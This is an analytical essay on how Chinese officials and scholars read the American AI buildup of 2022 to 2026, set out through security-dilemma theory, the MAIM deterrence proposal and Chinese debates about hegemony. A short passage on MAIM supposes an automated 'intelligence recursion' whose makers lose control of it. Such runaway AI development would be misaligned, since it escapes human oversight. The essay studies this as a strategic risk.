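# How China reads the American AI buildup: competition, dominance and the security dilemma

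## What the security dilemma is and which American measures are in question

Since 2022 the United States has subsidised domestic chip factories, encouraged the building of very large data centres, put AI into its armed forces and restricted China's access to advanced chips. Officials, officers and scholars in China have to judge the purpose of these measures. They could be prudent competitiveness, in which a country builds up its industry and forces to avoid depending on others or losing a war. Or they could be a dominance bid, an attempt to gain an AI lead large enough to impose terms on every rival. The answer matters because one prominent proposal for keeping the most dangerous AI projects in check works only if each power can recognise a dominance bid and leave ordinary competition alone.

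The security dilemma is an old idea in the study of international relations. *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) describes groups that live side by side with no authority above them. Each fears attack, so it gathers power to escape the power of the others. This makes the others less secure, so they prepare for the worst, and a "vicious circle of security and power accumulation" begins even if no group wants conquest.

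The standard treatment of the security dilemma is *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* by the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), which gives the example of the British navy. Britain needed a fleet strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such fleet could also raid foreign coasts and cut off foreign trade, so Germany's colonies and commerce were vulnerable to it whatever Britain intended. Jervis compared the general situation to Rousseau's stag hunt, in which hunters who work together all eat well, but any one of them can chase a rabbit and leave the rest with nothing. Every hunter would prefer to cooperate, but one may still desert because he suspects that another is about to.

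In Jervis's account, the strongest driver of the dilemma is a state's fear that it will hold back while the other side does not. A state can wait for clear evidence only if it could survive being cheated; otherwise it must react to the first ambiguous sign. He cited the American quarrel over the hydrogen bomb, in which opponents of a crash programme thought the United States could safely let the Soviet Union build the bomb first, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe nearly certain.

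### Offence, defence and telling them apart

Jervis argued that two variables determine how severe the security dilemma is. The first is whether offence or defence has the advantage, meaning whether it is easier to destroy an enemy's army and take its land or to hold one's own. Where defence is stronger, a state that arms gains more safety than its neighbour loses, so the neighbour can restore its position with a smaller build-up and the arming tapers off. The second is whether an observer can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. Combining the two variables gives four situations.

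| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Observers cannot tell the two apart | Doubly dangerous. Peaceful states buy the same arms as aggressors and have reason to strike first. Europe before 1914 came close. | The dilemma exists, but states can often make their security needs compatible. Most of history looks like this. |
| Observers can tell the two apart | No dilemma, but aggression can succeed. Peaceful states can arm differently from aggressors and get warning of attack. | Doubly stable. |

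Offensive and defensive measures are often hard to tell apart. In a 1903 British army memorandum on railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, W. G. Nicholson wrote that a British line would bring Britain a "defensive advantage" and that a Russian line would bring Russia an "offensive advantage". He left out the possibility that neither side would build. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman at the disarmament talks between the wars, thought the distinction depended on which end of the weapon one was looking at. Sir John Simon, the British Foreign Secretary, answered that many cases still fall clearly on one side or the other, even if the line is blurred.

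Jervis sided mostly with Simon, and listed the signs that observers have used to tell offensive arms from defensive ones. Forts and fixed guns cannot be used to invade, whereas weapons that depend on surprise are nearly always for attack. A railway or port with no commercial value alarms rivals more, since its only use would be military. So does a stock of arms larger than defence seems to need. Neville Chamberlain asked in 1939, for this reason, why Germany could want more arms when no coalition could successfully attack it. All these inferences can mislead. A peaceful state may buy offensive weapons because defence costs too much, because it may have to win back lost ground, or because it has promised to fight for an ally.

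Leaders worsen the security dilemma when they assume their good intentions are obvious. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the American Secretary of State, told the Senate that any nation that complained about the NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when no one is pursuing them. By that reasoning, a rival's alarm proves its guilt. But Jervis also warned of the opposite error. British leaders in the 1930s, with the lessons of the First World War in mind, treated Hitler as a man with limited grievances whom a fairer settlement would satisfy.

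Some scholars doubt that these variables make much difference. Rosato (2026) argues in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost invariably makes them compete. He reasons from structural realism, which explains what states do chiefly by the lack of any authority above them. If he is right, clearer signals about what a data centre is for would reduce tension less than Jervis's scheme implies.

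### Spirals, deterrence and greedy states

In an earlier book, *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis contrasted two accounts of how rivals end up at war. A teaching handout, MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, compares them. In the spiral model, a state punishes its rival and expects better behaviour. The rival becomes frightened and hardens its position, the state concludes that it was too mild, and minor differences escalate into a confrontation. In the deterrence model, a state makes a concession, and its rival takes this for weakness and demands more. When the state finally means its warnings, the rival no longer believes them. The remedy is conciliation in the spiral model and firmness in the deterrence model, so a government that picks the wrong model will often make things worse.

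According to the handout, the choice should depend on whether the other state is an aggressor, whether it knows that it is one, whether its demands are legitimate, and whether a concession would help it take more later. Advanced chips clearly would, which makes a concession on chips riskier than a conciliatory speech.

Charles Glaser, another American political scientist, thought the usual labels "expansionist" and "status quo" were too imprecise, because a state may expand out of fear. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy*, Glaser (1992) called states "greedy" if they want to expand for reasons other than security, and "not-greedy" if they don't. Greed and insecurity can vary independently, so there are four kinds of state. The spiral model fits a rival that is insecure and not greedy, and the deterrence model fits one that is greedy and secure. Neither covers a state that is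 both greedy and insecure, which Glaser thought was the most important omission. Chinese observers could well see the United States as such a state, afraid of losing its position and ambitious to extend it.

Glaser also noted that one of the deterrence model's assumptions is that the rival understands that the defender is not greedy. This is a large assumption for American policy towards China. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) summarises the standard advice, which is to deter a greedy state, whereas an insecure one brings the security dilemma into play. An American who believes China is greedy may therefore recommend military advantage and visible resolve. Whether that policy steadies or frightens China depends partly on what China already believes about American aims.

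Jervis observed that states tend to assume the worst when they see a rival's buildup that could serve either purpose. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, objected that this is a mistake in logic, because if an insecure state and a greedy one would buy the same arms, the purchase gives the rival no reason to change its estimate of the buyer's motives. Drawing on work by Andrew Kydd, Glaser noted that suspicion can still spiral among rational states as long as the rival sees some chance that the arming state already feels safe, since a state that feels safe and keeps arming probably wants something other than security. A Chinese analyst who thinks America has little to fear will therefore be more suspicious of the same factory or data centre than one who thinks Washington is frightened.

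### Deterrence by sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) applied these ideas to AI in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper sets out a plan for a world in which states expect superintelligence, which is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The plan's three parts are deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness.

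The deterrence part, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), begins from the fear of a "strategic monopoly", a lead so great that it upsets the nuclear balance and leaves every rival at the leader's mercy. The most likely route is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human involvement. Suppose one system does world-class research at a hundred times human pace, and its owner makes 10,000 copies. Even if overall progress speeds up only tenfold, a decade of development fits into a year. Rivals are in danger whether the project succeeds or its makers lose control of it, so the paper argues that they will act before either happens. They will spy on the project, then sabotage it covertly, then launch open cyberattacks on its data centres or power supply, and as a last resort bomb it or widen the conflict.

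Hendrycks and colleagues hold that this is already the default, since large data centres are easy to find and very hard to protect. Burying one would take three to five times as long as building it above ground. They want the powers to stabilise the standoff by agreeing on what each step of escalation means, building data centres away from cities and accepting inspection, so that nobody attacks a facility that only serves consumers. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) later defended the scheme against critics who doubt that such threats would deter or that rivals would see enough in time. They confirmed that fully autonomous AI research is worth deterring, and rejected "AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks) as too vague a threshold.

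Nonproliferation is meant for terrorists and other rogue actors. It covers tracking AI chips, guarding model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) and building safeguards against misuse. The competitiveness chapter is about states, and recommends these things:

- secure supply chains for drones, many of whose parts now come from China
- AI in military command and control, with human approval for the gravest decisions, and in cyber offence
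- government subsidies for advanced chip factories at home, because a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would cut off the West's supply
- easier immigration for AI scientists
- legal duties for AI agents, and measures to keep politics stable through mass automation

The chapter therefore explicitly includes two of the American measures, subsidised chip factories and military AI. Export controls are harder to place. The paper discusses them at length as a way to keep chips from rogue actors, but its example of smuggling is a shipment rerouted from Singapore to China, and the competitiveness chapter's overview also lists them as a way to guarantee access to chips. Large data centres appear mainly as targets, and the chapter does not recommend building them. The paper rejects a government-led "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence, which the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a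 body that advises Congress, had proposed in 2024. It argues that China would not sit idle while such a project went ahead.

So the plan asks states to compete hard in chips and weapons and to sabotage one another only over a bid for monopoly. This works only if rivals can tell the two apart, but both use mostly the same equipment. A factory that frees American companies from dependence on Taiwan also adds to the stock of chips that a recursion would need. From a satellite, a data centre used to answer customers' questions looks like one full of automated researchers. Commercial value made Jervis's railways less alarming, but here it is weak evidence against a bid for dominance, which could develop inside a profitable business.

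The paper itself shows how narrow the gap is. Its list of possible "superweapons" includes next-generation drones and an AI cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure, and its competitiveness chapter recommends drones and AI for cyber offence. The recommended weapons differ from the superweapons in degree and purpose, but an outsider cannot see their purpose. Private plans blur the line further. Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter a recursion, yet they report that most frontier AI companies, whose data centres Washington encourages, are planning for one as part of their ordinary business.

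How dangerous this is depends on whether a lead in AI could be decisive, which Chinese and American experts dispute. If it could, the rivalry fits the most dangerous case in Jervis's table, and states have strong reasons to act early. The confusion is less dangerous if the state behind can always catch up or disable the leader's project.

### The American measures, 2022 to 2026

The list includes steps that loosened controls as well as those that tightened them, and one private project that the White House promoted.

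- 9 August 2022: President Biden signs the CHIPS and Science Act, which subsidises chip factories in the United States.
- 7 October 2022: The Commerce Department restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment.
- 28 August 2023: The Pentagon announces Replicator, a programme to field thousands of autonomous systems.
- 17 October 2023: The Commerce Department extends the chip controls to more products and countries.
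- 24 October 2024: Biden signs a national security memorandum on military and intelligence uses of AI.
- 2 December 2024: The Commerce Department adds high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools to the controls.
- 13 January 2025: The Commerce Department announces worldwide licensing of AI chips, which the Trump administration drops in May.
- 14 January 2025: Biden orders agencies to make federal land available for AI data centres.
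- 21 January 2025: OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle announce Stargate, a data-centre venture, at the White House.
- April 2025: The government requires licences to sell China Nvidia's H20 chip, then agrees in July to grant them.
- 14 July 2025: The Pentagon announces AI contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 23 July 2025: The Trump administration publishes its AI Action Plan and orders faster permits for data centres.
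- 22 August 2025: The government agrees to take a stake of about 10 per cent in the chipmaker Intel.
- 24 November 2025: President Trump launches the Genesis Mission, a federal programme of AI for science.
- January 2026: Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directs the armed forces to become an "AI-first" force.
- January 2026: The Commerce Department opens sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China to case-by-case review.

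## The view that the United States is seeking AI hegemony

Chinese writers who see these measures as a bid for dominance can cite the Trump administration's own words. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), headed "Winning the Race", opens with President Trump's statement that the United States must "achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Three of his advisers, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, signed the introduction, which begins by describing the country as in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". The government's web page for the plan opens with the same phrase.

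The advisers reason in the plan that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem (the chips, models, software and users that depend on one another) will set the world's standards and "reap broad economic and military benefits". They also want the armed forces to adopt AI aggressively to keep "global military preeminence", and diplomats to turn America's present lead into "an enduring global alliance". American analysts read these lines much as Chinese ones do. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in its *Noteworthy* (2025) of the administration's goal of maintaining "U.S.-led global technological dominance".

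A suspicious reader will also notice that the advisers think America is already ahead in data-centre construction, computing hardware and models. Such confidence makes the buildup more suspicious, according to the reasoning that Glaser took from Kydd. The advisers are less confident about electricity, complaining that American capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China built out its grid.

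This administration also uses the word "dominance" freely, and had set up a National Energy Dominance Council five months earlier. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, gave a more mundane explanation in Defense One's *How the White House AI plan helps, and hurts, in the race* (2025), saying that the plan reads "just like a wish list from Silicon Valley". Trump's phrase about unchallenged dominance does fit the definition of a dominance bid, but the advisers' case for it rests on market size and standards, which are very different from the sudden monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues fear.

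### Cai Cuihong's three stages

Cai Cuihong is a professor of American studies at Fudan University in Shanghai and deputy director of an AI governance centre there. In a Guancha.cn interview, *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), which Fudan published in English that August, she divided American policy into three stages.

In Trump's first term, officials acted against particular companies and transactions. They put firms they judged to be a risk, such as Huawei, on the Entity List, a Commerce Department register of foreign firms that Americans need a licence to supply. In other cases they blocked an investment or refused an export licence. AI was one strategic technology among several, and Cai does not think the administration aimed its 2019 American AI Initiative specifically at China.

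In Cai's account, the Biden administration asked what limits a country's AI and looked for control points at every stage, from chip design and fabrication through software tools and high-bandwidth memory to model training. It moved from targeting individual products to targeting "the entire process" that gives China its frontier AI. Officials described the policy as a "small yard, high fence", meaning tight restrictions on a few critical technologies. Cai argues that the yard kept growing as they added equipment, software and memory.

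She sees a shift in Trump's second term towards "contesting dominance over the global AI ecosystem". As evidence, she cites the Action Plan's programme to export the "full AI technology stack" (hardware, models, software, applications and standards) to any country willing to join an American AI alliance. She also finds this stage less bound by rules than Biden's and more open to presidential discretion and to commercial and political deals.

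The stages match the public record, and the scope widens from firms to a whole industry and then to third countries. A bid for dominance would expand this way, but governments also tend to extend controls that keep failing, whatever their purpose. A ban on one company, for instance, leaves every other company free to buy the same chip. Cai herself observes that the controls failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier, and cites Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026.

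Trump's advisers also give a defensive reason for the export programme, though it is harder to explain as a way to stop leaks. If America does not meet the world's demand for AI, they write, other countries will "turn to our rivals", and allies may come to depend on an adversary's technology. Cai wants China to make a similar offer. Its open models, which anyone can download and adapt, would give countries such as France and Japan an alternative to relying on one supplier, though she adds that this should not mean swapping dependence on America for dependence on China. Officials in both countries can sincerely describe their own exports as protection against the other's.

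Controlling an ecosystem is also not in itself a bid for dominance. If most of the world ran on American AI, Washington could put pressure on its customers, but it could not dictate to China in the same way, because China makes its own models and would be outside the system. To give Washington dominance over China, the ecosystem would have to fund a lead in capability that China could not match, and Cai does not claim that it will.

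### From technology to power

Cai makes a more sweeping charge in Cai and Wang (2026), *从技术到权力* (From Technology to Power), a Chinese journal article written with Wang Yibo. They argue that Obama, Trump in his first term and Biden all treated AI as a technical tool, and saw the government's job as helping American researchers stay ahead and regulating the risks. Since 2025, they write, a logic of power has taken over. In their account, Trump counts AI capability as a part of national power, alongside older measures such as GDP and military spending. He also uses AI policy to display his personal power, for instance by cancelling Biden's orders. And he has made AI a goal of American power, seeking a complete American supply chain at home and, abroad, a global ecosystem under American leadership that consolidates the country's "global hegemony".

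In Cai and Wang's account, the United States seeks hegemony by making other countries dependent on its technology. A country that accepts an American package gets technology, trained people and computing power, but also takes on American standards. Because chips and data centres are hard to replace once in use, the country loses its say over standards, supply chains and data. They say this turns an ordinary division of labour between companies into a hierarchy with Washington at the top. They point to the export programme, to a proposed "Tech Corps" of American specialists who would guide developing countries in using American systems, and to Pax Silica, a supply-chain framework whose signatories, according to PBS, include Japan, Britain, Australia, the Philippines, Israel and India.

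Cai and Wang see the same ambition in the chip industry. American companies have 46 per cent of the world's chip design, 42 per cent of sales of chipmaking equipment and 72 per cent of design software and licences. They think the administration is combining these strengths with domestic subsidies to gain exclusive control over the world's supply of advanced chips.

They have no consistent test for telling policies that support technology from policies that seek power. They list Biden's $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry as support for technology, but Trump's increase in the chip tax credit from 25 to 35 per cent as a step towards exclusive control. They attribute to the logic of power both Trump's decision to free companies from regulation and his officials' consideration of reviewing new models after Anthropic's Claude Mythos proved very good at hacking. Since they explain both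 looser and tighter regulation in the same way, neither gives their explanation much support. They also write that Trump already saw AI in his first term as a way to consolidate American technological hegemony, which makes the break of 2025 look less sharp.

Their claim about personal power may even weaken the case that the United States is seeking dominance. A president who treats AI policy as a display of his own authority may trade away a national advantage for a deal he can announce. The administration's decisions to let Nvidia sell its H20 and later its H200 chips to China are easier to explain this way than as steps in a plan for monopoly.

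### What critics mean by hegemony

Western scholars often use "hegemony" as a neutral word for leadership. In Chinese politics, the equivalent term, *baquan*, is a criticism of a strong state that bullies weaker ones, and critics of American AI policy apply it to several things.

China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) has mostly used "AI hegemony" to mean the suppression of Chinese companies. On 27 July 2026 a ministry spokesperson condemned American threats to investigate and sanction Chinese AI firms as "a typical form of AI hegemonism". The Chinese text (商务部, 2026) uses the term *rengong zhineng baquan zhuyi*, which CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, a Georgetown University translation, translates as "hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere". American officials had accused the firms of distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of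 another to reproduce its abilities. The spokesperson called this accusation a pretext and said that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the United States dominates the field. The ministry was defending Chinese companies from sanctions, and its complaint was about how Washington treats a rival that is catching up.

Li Yan made the same charge at greater length in *携手反对人工智能霸权行径* (Jointly Oppose Hegemonic Conduct in AI), published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal (Li, 2026). Li argues that the United States builds hegemony on a technical advantage and, when someone challenges it, coins an alarming new term, casts itself as the victim and the challenger as a thief, and imposes sanctions. Li compares the quarrel over distillation with American complaints about Chinese hackers in 2013, the year Edward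 Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance. Li also quotes Xi Jinping's speech in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, in which Xi called for joint opposition to stretching the idea of national security in AI and to putting one country's security above that of others. The word "hegemony" is Li's and does not appear in the sentence quoted from Xi.

By September the Commerce Ministry was also accusing Washington of trying to control the market. After three American security agencies issued a notice about distillation by Chinese AI companies, the ministry's spokesperson said Washington was pursuing "technological hegemony" and a "compute monopoly", Xinhua reported in *商务部回应美发布中国人工智能企业对美蒸馏活动相关网络安全公告* (2026). The spokesperson accused Washington of turning resources that should be open to the whole world into the property of a few companies, and of using the security services to protect those companies'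 interests. This is an accusation of large-scale protectionism, and it could be true even if the American government had no military plans for AI.

Others have rule-setting in mind. A China News Service article of October 2026, which 东方财富网 reposted as *美国AI霸权与数字殖民的实质与对全球危害* (2026) (The Nature and Global Harm of American AI Hegemony and Digital Colonialism), lists a monopoly over rules alongside data plunder, technology blockades and the manipulation of opinion. Trump's advisers openly want American AI to be the world's "gold standard", so critics hardly need to infer a motive, at least on rules. But a country can set technical standards without being able to coerce a nuclear power.

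The military charge comes closest to alleging a bid for dominance. Liu Shengxiang and Li Zhihao of Shanghai International Studies University argued in *美国军事战略的人工智能化趋势及其影响* (The Trend towards AI in American Military Strategy and Its Effects, 2024) that the United States was rebuilding its forces around AI to win the competition between great powers, continuing a tradition of winning through technology. They expected AI to weaken nuclear deterrence because it is hard to trace and spreads easily. If nuclear weapons protected China less, an American lead would be more frightening. But a technology that spreads easily is a poor basis for a lasting monopoly. In their abstract, Liu and Li also write of winning a competition and do not use the word "hegemony".

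Foreign Minister Wang Yi, a member of the Party's Politburo, used "hegemony" in its broadest sense at the United Nations in September 2024, when he said that AI should not be a tool for maintaining hegemony (Xinhua, *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony*, 2024). Here hegemony is the position a great power already holds, and AI is a means of keeping it. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun used the word similarly in January 2025, when he said that Washington was restricting chips to maintain its hegemony and to deny developing countries their right to technological progress (Mo, *China voices opposition to US new export rules*, 2025).

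Officials who speak for the government have mainly accused Washington of holding China back and trying to monopolize a market. The broader claim that Washington has a plan for global control comes from scholars and commentators, who write with less authority. A country seeking dominance would need to hold its rival back, because slowing the rival widens its own lead, but a country that feared being overtaken would do the same.

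### Fear of the Chinese military as an explanation

Washington replies that it restricts chips because of what China's armed forces could do with them. The White House plan says that advanced computing enables "economic dynamism and novel military capabilities", and that denying it to adversaries is therefore "a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Cai accepts that part of this is sincere. In the Guancha.cn interview, she says that the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies worry about whether a technology would help China modernise its military, so they are inclined to restrict it in advance even where it has great commercial value.

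This reply weakens the inference that critics draw from Biden's controls. The chips that train a chatbot can also train a model that picks targets or breaks into networks, and an exporter cannot easily sell them for one use and withhold them for the other. A government that feared only the Chinese military would therefore have good reason to restrict the whole process that produces frontier AI, and so would a government that wanted to dominate. The controls must be about equally likely under either motive, so by themselves they should hardly sway an undecided observer.

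Liu and Li's article shows how each side can keep the other afraid. Liu and Li describe an American military drive and advise China to watch it closely and prepare a response. An official in Washington could cite that advice as a reason for tighter controls.

But the advisers' sentence also supports the complaint that Washington wants to hold back China's development as well as its army. They do not confine their case to weapons, and they mention economic dynamism before military capability and geostrategic competition before national security. The threats over distillation further support the complaint. According to the Commerce Ministry, nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, and a start-up in California that runs such a model does little for the People's Liberation Army. There are security arguments for a ban, such as the risk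 of hidden backdoors, but a desire to protect American companies' sales explains it at least as well. None of this shows that Washington is seeking dominance.

Not all scholars who take a dark view of American policy expect confrontation. In *特朗普 2.0 时期中美人工智能博弈的新阶段* (The New Stage of Sino-American AI Competition under Trump 2.0), Lu Chuanying and Cai Yue (2025) of Tongji University regard national security as central to Trump's policy, but still see considerable room to cooperate on AI safety and on preventing the spread of intelligent weapons. In *超越"修昔底德陷阱"?* (Beyond the "Thucydides Trap"?), Cai Cuihong calls the relationship "symbiotic competition", in which shared supply chains, common risks and ties between researchers make it hard for the rivalry to become pure confrontation.

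## The view that the United States is defending a lead it cannot turn into dominance

Other Chinese writers think the United States is ahead in AI, worried about losing its lead, and unable to turn that lead into dominance. The clearest example is Li Yan's December 2025 article on the Genesis Mission, President Trump's federal programme to use AI for science. Li directs the institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency.

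### The Genesis Mission

Trump's order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (White House, 2025) puts the Secretary of Energy in charge of building an "American Science and Security Platform". The platform will combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, companies' cloud computing, the government's scientific data, models trained on those data, and laboratories where AI directs the experiments. The Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 national challenges in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Much of the work depends on money from Congress. The Department of Energy wants the mission to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade.

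In the Genesis Mission order, Trump writes of "a race for global technology dominance" and compares the effort with the Manhattan Project. Chinese scholars disagree on the comparison. *National Mobilization for the AI Era* (Xin, Yao and colleagues, 2026), from Fudan University, calls the mission a nationwide mobilisation on the scale of the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme. *America's Genesis Mission* (Li, 2025) describes the comparison as little more than "a political rallying point".

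Li takes the ambition seriously, describing the mission as "a major U.S. effort to solidify its dominance in AI". Li thinks the order is clearly aimed at China, though it names no rival. In Li's account, Washington was worried that chip embargoes and spending by large technology companies had not stopped Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen from becoming some of the leading ones, so it turned to basic research that private firms avoid. Li overstates this worry by writing that Trump's order acknowledges that American science lags behind China's, since the order contains no such admission.

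Li then argues that the method that produced the bomb will not work for AI. The bomb was a single engineering goal, and the United States and its allies pursued it in wartime by secretly concentrating people and money. AI depends on data, algorithms and computing power that keep changing, and its value comes from its use across the whole economy. Technology, talent and capital now move freely, so no country can monopolise AI. China also has a strong industrial base and a huge market, and has advanced its algorithms despite the chip restrictions. Li therefore expects a "protracted war", a phrase Chinese readers know from Mao's 1938 lectures on how a weaker China could outlast Japan.

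Li also points to three practical obstacles. The mission needs steady money for many years, but the administration has cut federal research funding and has limited time left in office. AI training and automated experiments need a great deal of electricity, and the grid is ageing. Government agencies, laboratories, universities and companies would have to share core data and intellectual property that each has reason to keep to itself.

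Li assumes that AI offers no single breakthrough comparable to the bomb, but does not discuss the "intelligence recursion" that Hendrycks and colleagues fear, which would be one. Technology and capital also move less freely than Li says, because American export controls exist to stop them. On the other hand, even the Manhattan Project gave the United States a monopoly for only four years, which supports Li's case.

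### Wanting dominance and being able to get it

Chinese leaders might stay calm about American policy because they think Washington doesn't want to dominate China through AI, or because they think it wants to but will fail. Only the first belief makes American intentions less threatening. A leader who expects a bid for dominance to fail will still see the United States as a greedy state, in Glaser's sense, and expect it to try again by other means. Expecting failure does make the threat less urgent because, as Jervis argued, a state that could survive being cheated can wait for clear evidence. But each American success gives Chinese leaders a reason to doubt that the bid will fail, and so a reason to be less calm.

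Li and Di Dongsheng both hold that Washington wants dominance and will fail. Di is a professor of international studies at Renmin University in Beijing who often meets officials from the Foreign Ministry and the state planning commission. In *China's AI Strategy*, a translation of an essay from September 2025, he writes that Americans hope to win the strategic competition by reaching the "singularity", a sudden leap to superhuman AI, before China does. He doubts the singularity will ever come. He also says American AI companies have "monopolistic ambitions", which he thinks China's open models are frustrating. Li's article appeared in English on a website for readers interested in US-China relations, where a Chinese author has some reason to talk down American prospects. Di wrote in Chinese for his university's monthly report, so his essay is somewhat better evidence that Chinese experts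 discuss American failure among themselves.

Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, makes neither claim. In *Behind America's New AI Policy*, Xiao (2025) argues that Biden and Trump both aimed to keep America's technological leadership and win the global competition. They differ over method. Trump wants fewer rules, faster permits for data centres, chip factories on American soil and wider use of AI in industry and the armed forces. Xiao traces much of this to the "tech right", a movement of conservative entrepreneurs and investors who want lightly regulated markets. Several of them took government posts or advised Trump.

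This continuity weakens Cai and Wang's claim that a logic of power took over in 2025. If the goal was the same under Biden, Trump's talk of dominance may reflect his style and his supporters more than a new plan. But Xiao also describes a wish to maintain military superiority and reshape supply chains in America's favour, so a reader who already thought Biden was seeking hegemony would find nothing here to change his mind. Xiao mistakenly calls Stargate, a private venture, a government programme, which makes American policy look more coordinated than it is.

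The claim that American aims have shrunk comes mostly from Chinese commentary on the Trump administration's December 2025 National Security Strategy. Fu Xiaoqiang, the president of CICIR, comes closest to making it. According to CNA's *Beijing Starts to Unpack the US National Security Strategy* (2025), Fu thinks Washington has stopped seeking "absolute dominance over China" and now wants to keep its advantages in key areas. Fu notes that the strategy no longer calls China the "most consequential geopolitical challenge", as Biden's 2022 strategy did, and thinks Washington lowered its aims because American superiority had eroded. A state that stops seeking dominance because it is too weak may try again when it is stronger, so even this claim about intentions depends partly on a judgement about American power.

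Fu's view that America is weakening is common. Wang (2025), in *Beijing Sees Opportunity in U.S. National Security Strategy*, found that Chinese assessments took the strategy as confirmation that American hegemony is declining and the country is retrenching. The Chinese government said very little, which Wang attributed to its wish to leave room for a bargain at a summit between Trump and Xi.

Sun Chenghao, also of Tsinghua, is more guarded. In The Carter Center's *The Sun Never Sets on U.S.-China Rivalry w/ Sun Chenghao*, a 2026 interview, he said the strategy puts order at home first, treats alliances as bargains and makes economic security the organising principle of competition with China. Some Chinese scholars conclude that Washington is narrowing the competition to the economic and technological core of power and a few flashpoints. AI and chips are in that core, so a narrower rivalry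 offers little relief there and could even bring more pressure.

Sun also described a "techno-political complex" in which the American state, technology companies, industrial policy and security agencies are merging. He thinks this makes the rivalry harder to reverse than a tariff dispute. He reported a growing belief in China that Washington is trying to redesign globalisation to preserve its technological primacy and its leverage over others. According to the Brookings essay *How China reads the 2025 US National Security Strategy*, Chinese analysts see Washington turning away from an explicit commitment to global hegemony, but think the strategy's failure to call China a "strategic competitor" is "more rhetorical than substantive". They regard the document as a compromise between military hawks, economic nationalists and "America First" politicians, and believe policy could harden quickly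 if Trump's priorities changed.

None of these writers says outright that Washington does not want to dominate. They are calm mainly because they are confident in China or doubtful about American power.

### Di's strategy for third countries

Di expects an American bid for dominance to fail but does not recommend restraint. Di thinks that data and cash flow may decide the competition, and that the more than six billion people outside China and the United States are the largest untapped source of both. In Di's view, the country whose AI serves them will collect more data and revenue, and its systems will improve faster.

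He therefore wants China to seize these markets early, with what he calls a "land-grabbing" mentality. He says the state should use subsidies, loans and diplomatic pressure to persuade as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI, and accept losses if necessary. The products he lists include self-driving cars, household robots, surgical systems and military operational systems. He also wants Chinese companies to keep offering open models for free. Di compares this with Mao's civil war strategy of "encircling the cities from the countryside", which meant gaining strength in the periphery before challenging the centre.

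This is very close to what Cai accuses Washington of doing with its export programme. Di presents the strategy as a way to win, not just as protection against American pressure. An American official who read Di's essay could conclude that China was the one seeking control of the world's AI ecosystem, and cite the essay as a reason to subsidise American exports. So the belief that America cannot dominate may encourage China to compete harder, and give Washington new reasons to fear it.

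Di is less certain of victory than his slogans suggest. In 2025 he thought the United States was still slightly ahead in AI, and he warned that losing gifted Chinese researchers to America, where pay is much higher, could decide the outcome. He described the contest over chips as a stalemate, but said China was building its own supply chain and would probably go on the offensive within five years.

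### The forecasts after a year

Li was right about money. In November, Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* that both chambers of Congress had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would cap spending on the Genesis Mission at about $468 million across three of the department's offices. Darío Gil, the mission's director, called it a "decade-long endeavor" and said, "We are limited by funding". The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or more than $30 billion in today's money.

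About 15 federal agencies have together committed more than $5 billion, but much of this is not new money. Kovac (2026) reported in July, in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*, that Trump's science adviser Michael Kratsios told Congress the money would come from the National Science Foundation, NASA and other agencies, while total federal research funding was due to fall in 2027. Li described this contradiction. According to Zhang (2026) in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Gil has disputed reports that his own office is diverting research funds to the mission.

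Li was too pessimistic about cooperation. The department demonstrated the platform in July 2026, within the order's deadline, and CDO Magazine reported that the platform would give users access to frontier AI models, laboratory data and simulation tools. By November the mission's consortium had grown to about 70 organisations. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits* (Wilkinson, 2026) reported that 11 companies pledged $2.4 billion in October, including $1 billion from Nvidia and $500 million from its competitor AMD. However, these pledges consist of AI tools and computing credits, which companies can share much more easily than the core data and intellectual property Li had in mind.

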